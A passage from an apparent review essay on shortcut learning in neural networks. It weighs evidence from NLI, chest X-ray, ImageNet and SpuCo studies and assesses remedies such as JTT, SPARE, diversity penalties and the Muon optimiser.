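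The HANS result is strong evidence that the models rely on the shortcut, but not that they represent the harder feature more weakly, since other researchers had decoded who did what to whom from BERT. When McCoy and colleagues added pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, the models' scores rose sharply. This suggests that the lack of exceptions to the shortcut in the original training data was a large part of why they relied on it. But the added pairs came from the same sentence templates as the test, so the models may partly have learned the templates.

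*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) used HANS to test Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, after fine-tuning it on MultiNLI. Further training on model-written pairs did not increase the model's reliance on these rules. HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both counted as "does not follow". This makes the test more forgiving than MultiNLI, because a model can confuse the two and still get the right answer.

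### When a telling word counts as a shortcut

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, took the strictest position on natural text. They argued that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should by itself carry information about the label, because other words can always reverse its effect. On this view, every correlation between one word and a label is an artefact of the dataset. Their test compares the share p of a word's examples that have a given label with the share p₀ expected if the word were uninformative:

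z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of examples containing the word. The larger z is, the harder it is to attribute the difference to chance.

The z-statistic measures how sure we can be that a correlation exists, not how strong it is. Suppose 35% of the hypotheses containing a certain word are contradictions, when 33.3% would be expected. With 1,000 such hypotheses, z is 1.1, which could easily be chance. With 100,000, it is 11.2. Larger datasets therefore produce more "artefacts" by this test even if the correlations stay the same. A correlation this weak is almost irrelevant to whether training suppresses the harder feature, however significant it is.

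The definition also includes words that help predict the label for good reasons. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting the easy examples from the training data, but pointed out that "animal" does follow from "dog", and a model needs examples to learn this from. They also noted that deletion can create a new shortcut. If we remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in entailments and neutral pairs, and becomes evidence against contradiction.

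In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether a trained classifier uses the surface patterns that correlate with labels in its data. A language model read training examples without their labels and proposed patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the patterns that correlated with a label in each of two separate parts of a 5,000-example sample. They then checked whether, on examples where the pattern pointed to the wrong label, the classifier still gave that label more often than it did when the pattern was absent. For patterns that passed, GPT-4o rewrote sentences to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and a second language model checked the rewrites. Ravuru and Srivastava then measured how far the classifier's probability for the pattern's label fell.

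One of the correlated patterns was the word "never", with an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction in MultiNLI. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are. "Never" is therefore a partial cue, much weaker than a planted background that matches the label 95% of the time.

Of ten patterns tested on MultiNLI, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, on six. RoBERTa did not depend on patterns that BERT used to predict contradiction. Both models learned the task from the same data, so the strength of the correlations can't explain the difference. The models differ mainly in their earlier training on general text, so the result supports the view that how easily a model can extract a cue matters, and that this ease depends partly on the model. On sentiment data, which is used to classify reviews as positive or negative, the procedure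 found correlated patterns but none that the models depended on.

The rewriting test is probably the best evidence that models use partial natural cues in text, but it has limits. The ten patterns were the strongest that survived several filters, so nine out of ten is not an estimate for natural cues in general. Removing "never" while keeping the label also requires other changes to the sentence, and the classifier may react to those. Most importantly, the test measures only reliance on a cue. A BERT model that uses "never" might still understand the premise as well as one trained on data where "never" carries no information. Ravuru and Srivastava also found correlations in RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot answers for testing reward models (which score answers during the training of chatbots). They did not run the rewriting test there, so those results don't show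 whether any reward model uses the correlations.

### Drains in chest X-rays

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. The drain is good evidence that the patient has a pneumothorax, but a hospital needs software mainly to find untreated cases.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a network trained on a large public set of chest X-rays. Its AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, which are the cases that matter most.

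The gap alone does not show suppression. Doctors tend to drain large pneumothoraces and leave small ones to heal, so the undrained cases are probably harder to see. A network trained on X-rays without any drains might also score 0.77 on the undrained cases, in which case the drains raised the score on drained cases without lowering the score on undrained ones. If it scored 0.85 instead, training with drains would have lowered the score on undrained cases. The two published scores are compatible with both possibilities.

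### Shape, texture and colour, one at a time

In a widely cited paper, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) claimed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. They tested the networks on composite pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin, and recorded whether the networks classified them by shape or by texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the composites on several grounds. Texture transfer also carries over colour and fragments of outline, and it covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture many more pixels. People in the comparison group answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. When the cues conflict, a network's choice may show only which cue stands out more, not which one it needs in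 ordinary pictures.

They damaged one cue at a time. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the squares, using a coarse grid to destroy the overall outline and a fine one to destroy the shape of parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. The test had 800 pictures in 16 everyday categories, and 20 people took it too. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

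| | Overall shape damaged | Shape of parts damaged | Texture damaged | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the networks depend mainly on the shape of parts. Modern training recipes greatly reduced this dependence in the same architecture, and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, came closest to people. Among ResNet-50 networks tested in other fields, medical networks were most sensitive to the loss of colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images were most sensitive to the loss of texture. The architecture was the same, so what a network relies on depends heavily on what is informative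 in its data.

The table is weaker evidence about texture than the paper's title suggests. By the paper's own measurements, the fine shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal. Some of the difference between 28% and 80% could therefore come from the shuffle removing more of its target signal. Most of the 800 pictures were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, which probably favours pictures with several good cues. Burgert and colleagues themselves warn that shuffling adds artificial edges, and that some modern training recipes include distortions similar to those in the test.

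Redundancy is a deeper problem for this method. Suppose a network uses shape and texture equally, and either is enough to identify the animal. Damaging either one alone would hardly reduce accuracy, so neither would appear to matter. High remaining accuracy shows only that the network can do without the damaged cue. Damaging two cues at once helps, and Burgert and colleagues did this with ordinary photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture and close to zero with only colour. Texture alone therefore carried information that the networks could use, as we would expect if natural cues overlap.

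Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found in *Noise or Signal* that ImageNet models can classify images better than chance from the background alone, and that more accurate models depend less on the background.

### Ten directions out of 2,048

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of its input a network uses, without naming cues such as texture or shape. The researchers used a frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on those numbers. They then used the small network's weights to find the few directions in the 2,048-dimensional space to which it was most sensitive.

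They tested the directions with a swap like Shah and colleagues'. They built a mixed input with one picture's values along the chosen directions and another picture's values along all the others, and checked which picture's label the network gave. Then they trained a new network with the chosen directions removed. Imagenette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, and the two-class version keeps only a fish and a dog breed.

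| Dataset | Directions | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Gives the label of the picture that supplied the chosen directions | Gives the label of the picture that supplied the rest | New network without the chosen directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 89.9% |
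| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% | 99.0% |

The small networks nearly ignored everything outside a handful of directions. The 62.5% for Waterbirds is also close to chance, because about three quarters of its birds are landbirds and two random pictures often share a label. Yet a new network using only the ignored directions did almost as well. With a different scale of starting weights, the networks depended less on a few directions. Fifteen directions on Imagenette then kept only 68.3% of the labels, compared with 80.0% accuracy on ordinary inputs.

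Morwani and colleagues interpret this result as simplicity bias on real data, but a network's dependence on a few directions doesn't establish that it has neglected a harder cue, even if the other directions contain useful information. A linear classifier for two classes always depends on exactly one direction, that of its weights, which can combine any number of cues. Even the best possible classifier can leave useful information in the other directions. For example, suppose two numbers each equal the label (+1 or −1) plus independent noise, with variance 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The best rule adds the first number to a quarter of the second and is right 87% of the time. This rule depends on one direction and uses both cues, yet the direction at right angles to it still predicts the label with about 65% accuracy.

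The frozen ResNet-50 had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes all ten Imagenette classes, so its features already separated them. The simplest cue available to the small network was probably this class information. The experiment is therefore informative about training a small network on pretrained features, but much less so about which cues a network learns from pixels.

The same experiments contain something rarer, a measurement of how far errors overlap on natural pictures. Morwani and colleagues report what share of the original network's mistakes the new network avoided. It was 21% for two-class Imagenette and 11% for the ten-class version. From these shares and the accuracies, we can roughly reconstruct the two-class case per 1,000 pictures:

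| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original network right | 900 | 34 |
| Original network wrong | 14 | 52 |

If the two networks' errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6 pictures instead of 52. If we treat their answers as two cues, the signal left for the second after the first, a − br, is about 0.04, compared with about 0.21 for independent errors. So the information in the unused directions was almost entirely redundant on this data, and a network that had learned the first set would gain little by learning it. Two networks that read the same frozen features may share more mistakes than natural cues such as shape and background would, so 52 may be an overestimate for such cues. But the result suggests that natural cues can be much more redundant than one would expect from their separate accuracies, because some pictures are hard to classify from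 any cue.

### Where a preference for simple rules helps

If gradient training generally lost useful information by preferring simple rules, networks with a weaker preference should do better on natural images. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such networks in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* Their earlier work had traced much of the preference to the activation function, the fixed curve (usually ReLU) that each hidden unit applies to its input. They used an outer training loop to adjust this curve. Each round trained a new network with the current curve, measured its accuracy on held-out data, and changed the curve to raise that accuracy.

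Teney and colleagues found that learned activation functions gained very little over ReLU on four standard sets of small images, including CIFAR-10. Those that started as ReLU ended up close to GeLU, a widely used smooth version of it. When the researchers trained networks on the same images to output the class as a single number, so that an image of a 7 should give a value near 7, the learned activations were clearly better, and the better networks computed more complicated functions. On 16 tabular datasets with mixed columns, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied by dataset.

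This is evidence that the preference for simple rules suits image classification, at least for small fully connected networks on small images. It is weak evidence about shortcuts, because the held-out pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. If a background predicts the label in both sets, using it raises the held-out score, so maximising this score favours networks that rely on it. In a separate test on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, a network with ReLU again used only the digits. An activation function chosen to favour the pictures shifted the network towards them, but with enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. Changing the activation function therefore affected how easily the network learned each cue but did not remove its preference for the easier one.

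Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, used larger models and tests from other sources. They adjusted the preference for simplicity in CLIP models by smoothing ReLU or rescaling a normalisation layer, and measured this preference by how strongly the model responds to coarse patterns compared with fine detail. They then fine-tuned the models.

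On CIFAR-10, strengthening the preference for simplicity raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on the original test and two newly collected ones from 90.7% to about 92%. However, its accuracy under a standard attack, which changes each pixel slightly to cause a mistake, fell from 41.2% to 26.6%. The wildlife dataset iWildCam is more relevant to natural shortcuts because its pictures come from fixed cameras, each with its own unchanging background, and the harder test uses cameras that were absent from training. With a mild increase in simplicity, the score on new cameras rose from 27.5 to 30.9 for a ResNet-101 but dropped from 27.4 to 27.0 for a ResNet-50. A vision transformer had its best average over familiar and new cameras when Chang and colleagues made it slightly more complex.

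Performance on new cameras fell less consistently than would be expected if a stronger preference for simple rules always increased reliance on backgrounds. But the differences are small, and "simple" here means coarse detail, so the preference could favour a deer's outline as much as the forest behind it. The safest conclusion is that the best degree of simplicity bias depends on the task and the model, and that resistance to attack and performance on new cameras are separate matters.

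### Why the natural evidence is hard to read

Natural datasets don't label the core cue. SNLI labels every sentence pair but doesn't record whether the premise supports that label clearly or barely. An X-ray dataset may record a pneumothorax without recording whether the collapsed edge of the lung is visible. We can therefore measure how well the shortcut predicts the label alone, but usually not how well the core cue does, or how often both fail together. If a model's accuracy drops on examples where the shortcut fails, the reason may be that the core cue is faint in those examples.

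Removing a cue to test its effect tends to change something else. Painting over a chest drain leaves a patch that may itself look unusual, and converting an image to greyscale removes colour from the animal as well as the grass. In an earlier example, a blanked-out handwritten digit resembled a 1. In text, deleting "never" from a sentence also changes its meaning.

Earlier training changes which cue is easy. BERT and RoBERTa used different patterns from the same data, and the Imagenette result depends on features that already encoded the answer. In the Waterbirds experiments, models probably recognized birds on grey backgrounds well largely because of ImageNet pretraining. When a pretrained model shows no suppression, the reason may only be that it learned the core cue before it was trained on data containing the shortcut.

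None of the studies above includes a comparison network trained on similar natural data in which the shortcut is uninformative. Sagawa and colleagues came closest by using a balanced subset of CelebA, but it was far smaller than the full dataset, and they compared worst-group errors without measuring decodability.

Chest X-rays would suit a proper version of this experiment. Radiologists would mark on every image whether a drain is present and how clearly the pneumothorax itself is visible. Researchers would then select unedited images to make training sets of the same size, with the same mix of clear and faint cases, in which the presence or absence of a drain matches the diagnosis 50%, 80%, 95% or 100% of the time. They would train networks on each set, both from random weights and from a pretrained model, and test them on images where the drain is uninformative about the diagnosis. For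 every network they would record how quickly it learned to detect the pneumothorax, how well a linear classifier could decode the condition from the network, and how much the presence of a drain changed the network's predictions.

The small number of exceptions limits the size of a balanced training set. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays with a pneumothorax, 800 of which show a drain, and 9,000 without one, 100 of which show a drain. A training set with equal numbers of all four combinations could then have only 400 images. That is too few to train an image network from random weights, so the study would need images from many hospitals, particularly of patients who have a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung.

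If gradient training suppresses harder cues in general, their decodability should already be lower at 80% or 95% correlation than at 50%, and larger training sets should not close the gap. If exceptions are enough to prevent suppression, the gap should shrink as the training sets grow and persist only at 100%. The role of ease could be tested by repeating the study with a second natural shortcut that agrees with the diagnosis equally often but is harder to detect, such as whether the patient was lying down for the X-ray. If the drain lowers decodability more than the patient's position does, at the same strength and with the same overlap of errors, ease of learning must account for the difference.

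## Whether methods tested on planted shortcuts work on partial ones

The X-ray experiment would be expensive, but the same dispute can be tested for less by trying existing remedies for shortcut learning on different kinds of shortcuts. Researchers developed most of these remedies on data like Waterbirds, where a single shortcut is strong and very easy to learn. If such data misrepresent natural cues, the remedies should do worse when the shortcut is weaker, or nearly as hard to learn as the core cue.

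### Finding exceptions from early mistakes

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need someone to label the shortcut in at least some examples. Two-stage methods try to avoid using those labels during training. They train a first network briefly, guess from its outputs which examples are exceptions, and train a second network that sees those examples more often. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two best-known versions. Just Train Twice (JTT) treats every example the first network gets wrong as an exception and repeats it many times. SPARE sorts each class into clusters by the first network's outputs and samples the small clusters more often.

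Both methods assume that the first network has learned the shortcut and little else. If the background predicts the class in 95% of the thousand photographs and shape predicts it in all of them, a network that has learned only the background misclassifies the 50 exceptions. If JTT shows each exception 19 times, the background becomes uninformative.

When cues are partial, JTT's result depends on what the first network has learned. In the earlier example, the shape is right 90% of the time and the background 80%, with independent errors. A first network that has learned only the background makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 photographs, and the shape is right in 180 of them. Showing each mistake four times makes the background uninformative and leaves the shape right 90% of the time, as JTT intends. But a first network that has learned both cues follows the shape, so it makes only 100 mistakes, all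 where the shape is wrong. The background is right in 80 of these. If JTT shows each mistake ten times, the shape is right in only 47% of the new training set and the background is still right in 80%, so the second network would learn the shortcut.

Wrong labels also make the method less reliable. If the background matches the true class in 95% of 1,000 photographs, and 10% of the labels are then flipped at random, a network that uses only the background makes 140 mistakes. Only 45 of these are correctly labelled exceptions, and the other 95 are ordinary photographs with the wrong label.

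### How many of the exceptions the methods find

Qiu and colleagues measured this by pausing the first network's training after every pass through the data, applying JTT and SPARE, and comparing the examples each method picked out (A) with the true exceptions (B). They compared the sets using the Jaccard score, |A∩B| / |A∪B|, which is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical. In the failing example above, the method picks 100 photographs, and 20 of them are among the 200 exceptions, so the score is 20/280, or about 0.07.

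Both methods found the exceptions well when the shortcut was much easier than the core cue, as in the parity strings. The first network then learned the shortcut in an early burst, and its mistakes were mostly exceptions. Scores were much worse on two harder datasets, with the Jaccard score staying below 0.5 throughout training on both. One was a staircase task with a ten-entry shortcut, right 90% of the time, and a fourteen-entry core cue, and the other was the cat and dog data with a 95% truck-or-car shortcut. In the staircase task, the network learned parts of both cues at once, so its mistakes never isolated the exceptions.

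Retraining on the best set of inferred exceptions gave a worst-group accuracy of 42% on the staircase data and 53% on the images. Qiu and colleagues also found that four such remedies led to a lower final correlation with the core cue than ordinary training did. On the staircase data, the correlation was between −0.31 and 0.28 with the remedies and 0.56 with ordinary training. On the images, it was between −0.22 and 0.15 with the remedies and 0.375 with ordinary training.

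A Jaccard score just under 0.5 doesn't fully explain such bad results. A method would score 0.5 if it picked 67 of the thousand photographs, including 39 of the 50 exceptions. Showing each of the 67 twenty times would lower the background's strength from 95% to 65%, and by the formula 4λ(1 − λ) the core cue would then keep 91% of its gradient. Something else must have gone wrong. Perhaps the network memorised the chosen photographs because it saw them so often, or the wrongly chosen ones had unusually misleading core cues.

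The two methods also scored poorly on the natural datasets that Qiu and colleagues tried, such as MultiNLI and CivilComments. This is unsurprising for MultiNLI because 93% of its pairs contain no negation word, so most of a network's early mistakes probably have nothing to do with the shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi similarly report that the scores researchers commonly use to select training examples depend largely on the shortcut and so fail to measure how useful an example is.

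### The same strength, but a harder shortcut

The comparison by Qiu and colleagues changed several things at once. Joshi and colleagues built a dataset, SpuCoMNIST, in which they could hold the shortcut's strength fixed and change only how easy it is to learn. A network sorts handwritten digits into five classes, and a coloured patch behind the digit matches the class in 99.5% of the training images. The patch is easier to learn when it is larger and, at a fixed size, harder to learn when its pixels can come from a wider area of the image. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the last column, each training batch contains every group equally often, which requires the true group labels.

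| Coloured patch | Ordinary training | JTT | Balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.0% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Medium | 66.0% | 65.0% | 92.9% |
| Small | 97.0% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Pixels from a narrow area | 44.6% | 82.7% | 86.3% |
| Pixels from a medium area | 44.3% | 75.1% | 92.9% |
| Pixels from a wide area | 86.4% | 32.5% | 92.2% |

The first column strongly supports the view that ease of learning matters. With the same 0.5% of exceptions, ordinary training got everything in its worst group wrong with a large patch and almost everything right with a small one. JTT did extremely well against the large patch, but against the patch with widely scattered pixels it was 54 points worse than ordinary training. Its results there varied by 44 points between runs, so it probably worked in some runs and failed in others.

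Joshi and colleagues also tested wrong labels, using the large patch. Mislabelling 0.1% of the images lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 64.4% and group DRO's from 74.8% to 56.9%. Even this little noise amounts to one wrong label for every five exceptions. Noise on the digits themselves did less damage, lowering JTT's accuracy to 69.0% at the highest noise level.

*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the same paper, repeats the comparison with realistic pictures. In its SpuCoSun data, the core cue is the kind of place, such as a residential or recreational area, and the shortcut is an object that an image generator added. The fast version uses a single object for each kind, such as a golf ball for sports equipment. In the slow version, sports equipment can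 be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball. The shortcut matches the label in 98.5% of the training pictures in both versions.

The slow shortcut hurt ordinary training less than the fast one, with a worst-group accuracy of 29.3% compared with 21.9%, but it was harder to remedy without group labels. JTT reached 63.5% on the fast version and 55.8% on the slow one, and SPARE reached 66.3% and 62.2%. Both methods mistook more of the exceptions for ordinary examples on the slow version. EIIL, which also infers groups, did about equally well on both versions, so not every such method has this weakness. Balancing the true groups worked better on the slow version, at 69.9% compared with 64.4% on the fast one. The slow shortcut was still easier than the core cue, so the test doesn't cover cues of equal difficulty.

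### Photographs with no pasted background

Joshi and colleagues criticize the usual image benchmarks because most have two classes and one very easy shortcut, they contain little of the noise found in real data, and networks need pretraining to do well on them. On Waterbirds, networks with random starting weights scored about 51% on the worst group, no better than guessing, even when training balanced the four groups exactly. A pretrained network reached 80.1% with ordinary training, early stopping and random changes to the images, close to JTT's 83.1%.

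Their alternative, SpuCoAnimals, contains unedited ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Landbirds usually appear on land, waterbirds on water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. Joshi and colleagues selected the pictures so that usual backgrounds outnumber unusual ones by 20 to 1. The shortcut therefore looks natural, but the researchers chose its strength. They used CLIP to sort the backgrounds, so some group labels are probably wrong.

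| Worst-group accuracy on SpuCoAnimals | ResNet-18, random starting weights | ResNet-50, pretrained with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.5% | 39.0% |
| JTT | 11.8% | 57.4% |
| SPARE | 31.2% | 61.6% |
| Balanced groups | 41.1% | 69.9% |

Balancing the groups shows roughly how much a method could gain if the exceptions were known. JTT achieved 7% of that gain when training started from random weights and 60% when it started from the pretrained network, while SPARE achieved about 70% in both cases. The two experiments differed in network size and in how the methods were tuned, so pretraining may not explain all of the difference in JTT's results. Even with balanced groups, the network trained from random weights got more than half of its worst group wrong, presumably because 500 exceptions per class are too few to learn a dog's size or a bird's type well.

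Tuning is an easily overlooked source of information about groups. Joshi and colleagues found that poorly chosen training settings could lower a method's worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points, and they used group-labelled validation data to choose the settings. JTT therefore avoids group labels in training but not in tuning. Without group-labelled data, a user could not tell whether the method had found the exceptions or, as in the earlier example, the photographs with a misleading shape.

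### Which properties the benchmarks control

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on some benchmarks did poorly on others, and that some benchmarks do not measure a method's performance meaningfully. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the task at hand. This is sensible, but the evidence so far suggests that the benchmark would have to match the task in the shortcut's strength, how easy the shortcut is to learn, and the overlap of errors. A user with natural data rarely knows all three.

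Some datasets let researchers set one or two of these. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) uses pairs of objects from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, to build training sets of 2,000 pictures in which each object appears in half the pictures. The chance that a picture contains the main object, given that it contains the other, ranges from 2.5% to 97.5%. Because each object appears in half the pictures, this chance equals λ. The paper's remedy, SPIRE, consistently improved accuracy averaged over the groups. Of the work covered here, this comes closest to testing remedies on partial natural shortcuts, although the paper warns that a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model relies on it.

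*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) has about 152,000 pictures of dogs on various backgrounds, made with an image generator and arranged into easy, medium and hard versions. In some versions each breed has its own background, and in others groups of breeds share groups of backgrounds. UrbanCars, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, has two planted shortcuts at once.

| Data | Strength of the shortcut | Ease of the shortcut | Errors in the core cue | Overlap of errors |
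|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings (Qiu and colleagues) | Any | Any | None | Not applicable |
| Pairs of numbers (Hermann and colleagues) | 50% to 90% | Any | Right in 90% | Adjustable |
| SpuCoMNIST | 99.5% in the main tests | Six settings | Noisy digits | Through wrong labels |
| SpuCoSun | 98.5% | Two settings | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| COCO pairs | 2.5% to 97.5% | Depends on the objects | Not controlled | Not controlled |

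Hermann and colleagues came closest to controlling all four properties, but they measured reliance and did not compare remedies. Joshi and colleagues could also have set the strength in SpuCoMNIST, but they tested noise only with the easiest patch and a 99.5% shortcut. Their results are therefore good evidence about harder shortcuts but much weaker evidence about partial ones.

Other benchmarks test models that are already trained. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best vision-language model tested scored 37.9% on questions that shortcuts make difficult, which suggests that large training sets do not remove the problem. But the experimenters did not control the training data, so we can't tell from the score how strong the shortcuts were or how easy they were to learn.

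### Training models to disagree

Two-stage methods need exceptions to work with. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, designed a method for data that has none. They train many classifiers on the same examples and penalise any two that respond to the same parts of the input. For each classifier, they compute the gradient of its top score with respect to the input, which shows which input values would change the answer. For classifiers 1 and 2 on an example h, the penalty is the dot product

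∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h),

summed over all pairs and all examples. If one classifier reads only the top half of a picture and another only the bottom half, the product is zero. Training cannot reveal which classifier uses the core cue, so someone has to choose one afterwards with other information, such as a small set of pictures in which the shortcut fails.

The test used pictures made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each block predicted the label perfectly. For each block, the table gives the accuracy of the best classifier when the other three blocks are random.

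| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary classifiers | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 96 classifiers with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that block predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The ordinary classifiers used only the digit, and adding the penalty recovered most of the information in the other blocks. Spectral decoupling, which instead penalizes large scores, did not help here.

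The gains on natural photographs were much smaller. In one dataset, networks are trained on six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and tested on the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The accuracy of the best of 64 classifiers rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, about the same as the 67.0% reached by spectral decoupling. On PACS, which tests whether a model trained on some visual styles can handle another, the best classifier improved from 82.9% to 84.2%. In both cases Teney and colleagues picked the best classifier by its test accuracy, so these figures are upper limits on what a user could get. Averaging the predictions of all 64, which doesn't require picking one, raised accuracy on the activity dataset from 63.1% to 66.1%.

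We would expect this difference between the two kinds of data if natural cues are partial. The ordinary classifiers already got well over half of the activities right in unfamiliar places, so they were not relying on the place alone, and the penalty had less room to improve them. The penalty may also separate cues that a good classifier would combine. If shape is 90% accurate and background is 80% accurate, using both improves the predicted probabilities, and two classifiers that each use one cue lose that benefit. Teney and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since with too many classifiers each may learn only part of a robust solution. Their activity classifiers also used the frozen features of a pretrained network, so the penalty could only affect which of the cues already represented in that network each classifier used.

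### Learning the cues at a more even rate

Another possible remedy is to change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The gradient for a weight matrix can be split into directions of different strengths. Plain gradient descent moves along each direction in proportion to its strength, while Muon makes all the steps roughly equal. Earlier researchers had argued that Muon does better when a shortcut is present, because plain gradient descent learns the simplest cue first.

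In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared the optimizer Muon with SGD, the usual form of gradient descent, on a planted shortcut. They trained a small image network on handwritten digits and added one pixel to each image at a position that identified the digit, so the pixel and the digit itself each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the network on images without the pixel and recorded its highest accuracy during training. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was intense.

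Their explanation comes from two-layer linear networks. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns one direction at a time, and a direction of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon learns all directions at the same speed, and each takes time proportional to √s. Suppose the digit has strength 4 and the pixel strength 1. Gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the pixel as the digit, so the network uses only the digit for a while. Muon learns the pixel in half the time it needs for the digit. If the strengths are swapped, gradient descent learns the pixel first and may never make much use of the digit, whereas Muon learns the digit alongside the pixel. Learning at an even rate therefore helps when the shortcut is stronger than the core cue and hurts when it is weaker.

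This is good evidence that no optimiser is best for all shortcuts, because the pixel's correlation with the label never changed. But the recorded peak is the best result at any point in training, and finding that point requires images without the shortcut. The pixel also predicted the label without exception. If there had been exceptions, learning the pixel first might only have delayed learning the harder feature.

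The linear account also suggests that Muon should have learned the vehicles in MNIST-CIFAR, but the network Yunis trained with Muon still did not use them. This may be because telling a car from a truck requires combining many weak directions, while a few directions can identify a digit. Even with equal steps along each direction, the network would then still learn the vehicles well after the digits.
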